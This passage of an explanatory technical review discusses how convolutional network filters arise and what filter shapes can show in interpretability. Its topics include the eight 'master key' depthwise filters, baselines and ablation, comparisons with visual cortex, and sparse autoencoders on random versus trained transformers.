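The sampled filters recover most of the accuracy lost by freezing ordinary random ones. In the 32-layer ConvMixer, they beat filters trained from an ordinary initialization. A Gaussian distribution captures only variances and correlations, so most of the filters' usefulness here does not depend on more specific shapes. Maennel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for 3 × 3 filters.

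Trockman and colleagues designed the formula after looking at trained filters and chose its settings partly by testing accuracy, so it is not a prediction from image statistics. It also worked poorly for 3 × 3 filters.

### Eight "master key" filters

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) propose that depthwise filters tend towards a general set, whatever the dataset, task or architecture. Their follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), reduces this set to eight filters.

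To find them, the team trained an autoencoder on 7 × 7 depthwise filters from released networks. The autoencoder compressed each filter to a single number and tried to reconstruct the filter from that number. The team decoded 50 evenly spaced numbers to get 50 candidate filters. They replaced every depthwise filter f in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its best approximation of the form af′ + b, where f′ is one of the candidates and a and b are numbers. They then repeatedly dropped the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight candidates remained, and a second search near the best candidates produced the final set.

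Four of the eight filters compare a pixel with its neighbour above, below, left or right. Two are broader edge detectors, one horizontal and one vertical. The last two are a small blur and a bright spot with a faint dark surround.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compare them with Gaussian derivatives. The slope of a Gaussian blob in the horizontal direction is proportional to

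−x exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²),

which has one light lobe and one dark lobe, like a Gabor filter with a single edge. If one ignores the signs of the weights, their spread (measured as a variance) is exactly twice as large across the edge as along it. For the two broader edge detectors, the ratios were 2.08 and 2.05.

The four neighbour comparisons fit less well. One of them also responded to brightness changes in the wrong direction, 29% as strongly as to changes in the right direction. Lindeberg and colleagues modelled these filters as differences between neighbouring pixels after slight blurring, and the bright spot as a sharpening filter. The table shows how well ConvNeXt V2 Tiny classifies ImageNet images with the learned filters and with these idealized versions.

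| Depthwise filters | Other weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6,624 trained filters | Unchanged | 83.0% |
| Closest of the eight learned filters | Unchanged | 76.7% |
| Closest of the eight idealized filters | Unchanged | 65.7% |
| Closest of eight random filters | Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Eight learned filters, frozen | Trained | 82.7% |
| Eight idealized filters, frozen | Trained | 82.5% |

Babaiee and colleagues regard the contrast with random filters as evidence that trained filters converge to these eight, but random filters are an easy comparison to beat. A 7 × 7 filter has 48 free dimensions once its mean is subtracted, so a random pattern explains on average only about 2% of its variance. Replacing a filter with a random pattern therefore destroys nearly all of it. A better comparison would use other smooth patterns, such as eight samples from Trockman and colleagues' formula.

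Replacing the trained filters with the eight idealized ones while leaving the other weights unchanged lowers accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, so the trained filters also contain details that the eight do not capture. These details matter little if the other weights can adapt. However, in the experiment with frozen idealized filters, Lindeberg and colleagues started from pretrained weights and used a fully trained network to decide which of the eight filters each channel would get, so training did not have to find a suitable arrangement.

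*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) independently arrived at a similar set, made up of six fixed edge detectors and two Gaussian blurs. It also found that depthwise filters that reduce the resolution usually resemble Gaussian blurs. This makes sense because blurring removes detail that is too fine for the coarser grid and would otherwise distort the result. The type of filter therefore depends partly on the layer's role in the architecture.

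All six derivative-like filters in the master set are horizontal or vertical. Either the photographs or the square pixel grid could cause this, and a survey of networks trained on upright photographs cannot show which.

### Filters whose input is itself learned

First-layer filters receive the prepared images directly, while third-layer filters receive the second layer's outputs, which change during training. Predicting deeper filters from images alone would require predicting each layer's filters, computing the statistics of its outputs and repeating the calculation for the next layer. Errors could accumulate, and the training objective could influence the result at every step.

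Even white noise becomes correlated after passing through a layer of overlapping filters, as in Linsker's model, so convolution creates some of the regularity that deeper filters could learn. The patterns Guth and Ménard found in deeper layers may therefore come partly from the architecture. Training the same networks on white noise with random labels would show how much the architecture contributes.

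Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on the human-made objects in ImageNet, then copied its depthwise filters into a new network and kept them frozen while that network learned to classify the natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as with newly trained filters. Shuffling the filters between layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%, and repeating the filters of the first three layers throughout the network gave 86.9% again.

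In a 2014 experiment, by contrast, Yosinski and colleagues transferred complete layers and lost more accuracy the more layers they transferred. A network that receives only depthwise filters can still learn how to mix channels, which is probably one reason for the difference. Modern networks and training methods may be another, since a ResNet50 with ordinary convolutions kept 92.5% of its accuracy after all its convolutional layers were transferred.

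Filters learned from one kind of image can work well on very different images. Babaiee and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt to recognize cat and dog breeds, using frozen filters from networks trained earlier on several datasets. Accuracy was 52.4% with filters from the same pet photographs, 61.9% with filters from food photographs, and 63.9% with filters from hand-drawn sketches. The food and sketch datasets were each more than ten times as large as the pet dataset, and larger datasets generally produced more useful filters.

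This result does not rule out an influence of images on the filters, even though sketches and photographs have quite different statistics. The experiment measures how useful the filters are, and networks trained on sketches and photographs could have learned different filters that work about equally well. The eight-filter experiments show how much the rest of a network can compensate for changes in its spatial filters.

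How a network combines channels depends more on the training task. Guth and Ménard studied this by fixing the spatial filters to their five leading patterns and the negatives of those patterns, so that training could change only how the network combined channels. Two networks can represent the same information in differently ordered or rotated channels, so for each layer, Guth and Ménard found the rotation that best matched one network's responses to the other's and applied it to the weights before comparing them.

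They then compared the covariance matrices of the channel weights on a scale where 0 means a random rotation and 1 means the best agreement that a limited number of weights allows. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar channel weights over many layers, though the similarity faded towards the output. Two networks trained with different random labels also agreed well up to about the fifth layer. But the similarity between networks trained with true labels and networks trained with random labels was only about 0.2, even though both learned from the same photographs and used identical spatial filters.

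## What filter shapes can show in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, usually by studying its weights and the responses of its units. Several combinations of images, objective and architecture can produce the same first-layer filter shapes, so these shapes are better evidence for some conclusions than for others.

### A catalogue of early units

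In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that networks consist of understandable features, patterns that a unit or combination of units responds to, and that the weights connect these features into small circuits. Their third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They describe all their claims as speculative.

The same team sorted the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, into families in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020). Most first-layer units are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, as in every vision model the team had examined. About a quarter of the third-layer units detect lines, and others detect small curves and corners. By the fifth layer, some units detect object boundaries and others detect fur. The team grouped the units by hand and regards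 many of the families as categories of convenience.

Researchers draw at least three conclusions from early filters like these. One is that the network has learned features useful for its task. Another is that different networks converge on the same features, in later layers as well as the first. A third is that a network and the brain share an objective, because neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) also have Gabor-like receptive fields.

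### Comparing rival hypotheses

An observation E favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B only if it is more probable under A. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = P(A)/P(B) × P(E|A)/P(E|B).

The left side is the odds after the observation, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it.

Suppose hypothesis A is that V1 maximizes sparseness, hypothesis B is that V1 maximizes the information it transmits, and A initially seems three times as likely as B. If each objective produces Gabor filters with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing Gabor filters leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Finding none would also leave the odds unchanged, because the probability of that is 0.05 under both hypotheses.

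If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60 instead, finding Gabor filters multiplies the odds by only 1.6, but finding none divides them by 8. Unusual filters can therefore be more informative than typical ones. For example, the full-patch sinusoids that Torralba and Weiss found in a contrastive network reveal more about how it was trained than Gabor filters would have.

Collecting more networks helps only if Gabor filters are more probable under one explanation than the other. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, ten independent networks with Gabor filters would multiply the odds by 1.7. Released networks are not independent, since many share training photographs or even starting weights.

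These probabilities are invented, and the real ones depend on the objectives being compared. Sparse coding and ICA both usually produce Gabor-like filters from whitened photographs, so finding such filters hardly helps to distinguish the two methods. SoftHebb learned few standard Gabor filters, so finding many of them would be some evidence against that rule.

### Usefulness

The InceptionV1 overview states that training creates a feature only if later layers can use it. This is true in the narrow sense that each small step changes a filter in a direction that reduces the training loss, given the current values of all the other weights.

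This does not show that the filters help the network recognize objects. When Chowers and Weiss trained networks on random labels, the filters changed considerably even though there were no meaningful categories to learn. The correlation between the filters' energy profiles before and after training was only 0.03 to 0.14. Those filters covered only 3 × 3 pixels, so the experiment does not show how often larger filters would become Gabor-like with random labels.

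Gabor filters in the first layer are good evidence that training changed that layer. They are much weaker evidence that the task required such filters, because deep networks have reached similar accuracy with a frozen random first layer.

### Universality

Olah and colleagues argue that universality is plausible because, if all vision networks learn Gabor filters in the first layer, it would not be surprising for later layers to share features too. But Gabor filters are about equally likely whether networks converge at every depth or only in the first layer, where they all receive similar photographs. To decide between these possibilities, researchers need to compare the later layers directly.

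The team found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. All four networks also had units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of place photographs, instead of ImageNet.

Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They also point out that two units can have highly correlated responses without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body would often respond to the same photographs.

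As in the surveys of released networks, even a perfect match would not identify the cause, because all these networks learned to classify photographs.

### Resemblance to the visual cortex

Brito and Gerstner warn that oriented filters are not enough to distinguish between theories of what the cortex optimizes, or between models of how its neurons learn. They advise similar caution about the variety of filter shapes, because network size and preprocessing can affect it more than the learning model does. They think the experimental evidence they considered does not determine what the cortex optimizes.

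The distribution of activity that sparse coding assumes does not explain why its filters form, although receptive fields are commonly explained this way. The learned activity generally does not match that distribution, and changing the assumption hardly affects the filters.

Another possible explanation for localized receptive fields in V1 is that each neuron receives connections from a limited area. If that is the whole explanation, localization would not depend on the higher-order statistics of images.

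Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, model V1 without any training objective for the receptive fields. They draw each neuron's weights at random from a Gaussian distribution with a chosen covariance matrix. If the eigenvectors of this matrix are φᵢ and their variances are λᵢ², the neuron's weighted sum is

w·x = Σᵢ zᵢλᵢ(φᵢ·x),

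where the zᵢ are independent random numbers with variance 1. Patterns with a large λᵢ contribute strongly to the response, and patterns with a λᵢ near zero are filtered out.

With a suitable covariance matrix, the random receptive fields closely resembled those recorded in mice and monkeys. Artificial networks with these random weights also learned from fewer examples than networks with unstructured random weights. The model shows that a set of filters can resemble those in V1 without any optimization of the individual filters. It does not explain how the brain acquires the covariance, because Pandey and colleagues designed the covariance to match the recordings.

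Even a better numerical match to V1 may not show that a network shares V1's objective. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* reports a setting in which untrained networks matched V1 better than networks trained by backpropagation.

### Describing what a unit computes

A filter's shape can still show what a unit computes, whatever caused that shape. A Gabor filter responds strongly to edges with a certain position and orientation, whether its weights come from labels, photographs or a programmer. Later layers receive these responses and may depend on them.

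In InceptionV1, for example, the Gabor filters in the first layer almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. Suppose a filter's weighted sum is 2 for an edge with its light side on the left, and −2 when the light side is on the right. The network then sets negative values to zero, so the filter outputs 2 and 0 for the two edges, and its negative outputs 0 and 2. The sum is 2 in both cases, so a second-layer unit that adds the two outputs detects the edge whichever side is light.

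The second layer's weights show this directly, because each of its filters covers only one position and so has a single weight for each first-layer filter. The explanation would hold even if photographs completely determined the Gabor filters.

Olah and colleagues use seven tests to check what a unit detects, illustrating them with curve detectors in the fifth layer. They generate images that make a unit respond strongly, and look at photographs that do the same. They also show the unit artificial curves, and rotate photographs to see whether a neighbouring detector responds instead. To test the connections, they examine how earlier units produce the response and how later units use it, then set the weights by hand to check that the proposed mechanism works. The hand-set weights behaved much like the learned ones.

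Together, these tests are strong evidence that the units detect curves. They do not explain why training produced the units, because a curve detector with a different origin would pass the same tests.

### Baselines

Comparing a trained network with suitable baselines can help identify what caused its filters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found apparently meaningful brain activity because they did not correct for the many statistical tests involved.

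The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing, a simple classifier could predict from its internal activity whether film reviews were positive or negative. A good score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for an untrained network.

The table shows how this applies to first-layer filters.

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained network | What a clear difference suggests |
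|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture | Training changed the filters |
| Network trained on random labels | Architecture, images and optimizer | The true labels affected the filters |
| ICA filters from the same patches | Prepared images | The filters are not just ICA's non-Gaussian directions |
| Network with different starting weights | Everything else | The filters vary by chance |

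In the first two comparisons, Chowers and Weiss's energy profiles show the effect of training much more clearly than the effect of the task. A comparison with random labels should use the same number of training steps for both networks, because their formula predicts that the most sensitive frequency changes during training.

The ICA baseline needs patches the same size as AlexNet's filters, with the same preprocessing, since both affect the filters ICA finds. AlexNet's filters have 363 weights each, so ICA could find up to 363 filters, while AlexNet has 96. Which ICA filters researchers select could then affect the comparison of sizes and orientations. A close match would show that the filter shapes alone are not evidence that training for classification shaped them, though it would not prove that the two methods work the same way.

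### Ablation and tracing

Ablation tests whether a trained network depends on a filter. Researchers remove the filter, for example by setting its output to zero, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Training with a frozen random layer instead tests whether a network can learn to do without particular filters. A network can depend heavily on filters it did not need to learn. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, for instance, accuracy collapsed when random patterns replaced the trained depthwise filters while the other weights stayed the same.

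Ablation can miss important filters if the network has several ways to compute the same thing. Suppose two identical filters detect vertical edges, and a later unit uses the larger of their responses. Removing either filter changes nothing, but removing both leaves the unit without information about vertical edges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. For first-layer filters, this could mean removing similar filters together.

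Setting a filter's output to zero can also make the filter seem more important than it is. Zero may be an unusual input for the later layers, and accuracy can fall for that reason rather than because the filter's information is missing. Replacing the output with its average over many photographs reduces this problem.

Tracing the connections leads to more specific predictions. In the InceptionV1 example, removing one filter of the pair should make the second-layer unit miss edges with the light side on the right, but leave its response to the other edges unchanged. That result would be much better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a general drop in accuracy.

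### Departures from the statistical prediction

Filters reveal the most about training when image statistics alone would be unlikely to produce them. InceptionV1's first-layer Gabor filters and colour detectors are unusually messy compared with those in other networks. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" tentatively suggests that the error signal may not have reached the early layers very well. If so, the messy parts of the filters reveal more about training than their general shape does.

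InceptionV1's fur detectors are harder to interpret. The team thinks they are probably specific to ImageNet, which has many dog categories and therefore many photographs of dogs. Either the labels or the photographs could be responsible, and training on the same photographs with random labels would help to distinguish the two.

An unexpected feature can also be better evidence than a Gabor filter that a network resembles the brain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these units and thought they might help detect object boundaries, especially against blurred backgrounds. Some neuroscientists told them that the brain might contain similar neurons.

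In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report something similar in mice. They recorded neurons while the mice viewed 5,100 ImageNet photographs, and trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used these networks to generate 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but had a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum. When they showed the images to the mice, the average response was 75% of the response to the neuron's best image.

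Many neurons had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to a fine texture even when it shifted, and the other responded to a fixed, coarser pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help detect boundaries between objects. The neurons do not match the network units exactly, because the description of the units does not require a fixed pattern on one side and tolerance to shifts on the other.

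Suppose the probability of finding mouse neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail is 0.30 if networks and brains tend to learn the same features, and 0.05 if they do not. Finding them then multiplies the odds in favour of shared features by 6. It would still not show that the mouse and the network have the same objective, because these boundaries occur in natural scenes and could affect both.

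### Interpretable features in random transformers

Researchers studying language models have run into a similar problem. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers often try to find features in a transformer's internal activity by training a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activity at each token from a few active units called latents. This method is closely related to sparse coding of image patches, but uses the transformer's activity instead of pixels.

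Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such features depend on the transformer's training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained normally, some still had their starting weights, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They trained the autoencoders in every case, even when the transformer was untrained.

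For each autoencoder, a separate language model wrote explanations of 100 latents based on examples of text that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the latent. The explanations scored about as well for random transformers as for trained ones.

Heap and colleagues also tested a control that gave each token new random input numbers every time it appeared. They expected explanations to score no better than chance here, and the scores were much lower than for the other models. Normally, a token has the same input numbers wherever it appears. Even a random transformer can preserve this regularity, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for a particular word.

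Random weights can preserve sparse structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active causes and the columns of D are their patterns. A layer with weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The patterns have changed, but the same few causes are active. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random nonlinear layers can even make activity sparser, but they leave open which of the two effects explains their results.

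### What the interpretability scores miss

Several researchers objected that the scores were similar because the test was too easy. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the study, one points out that latents for single tokens are the simplest to explain, since "activates on this word" is enough to score well. Another would bet that the features of trained models are much better.

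The discussion also cites a 2023 experiment by Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. One participant adds that a trained model can have features for a token's position in the text, which they would not expect in a random one. But another is not surprised that autoencoders find features of the data rather than of the model.

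Another measurement by Heap and colleagues supports part of this objection. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is 0 for a latent that responds to only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose with depth in trained transformers, but it was generally lower in random ones and did not rise in the same way. The features therefore differed, although their interpretability scores were similar. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that autoencoders find something extra in trained models.

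Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse by keeping the trained transformer but restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the patterns it used for reconstruction stayed at their random starting values. In another, each pattern could move at most 37 degrees from its starting direction. A third version fixed the weights that determine when each latent becomes active.

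These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). The second result shows that success in ablation and similar intervention tests does not guarantee that a method has found the features the network learned.

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each example, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, this type recovered 99.9%, while the other three found almost none. As in Rehn and Sommer's models of vision, the way a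 method enforced sparseness strongly affected what it learned.
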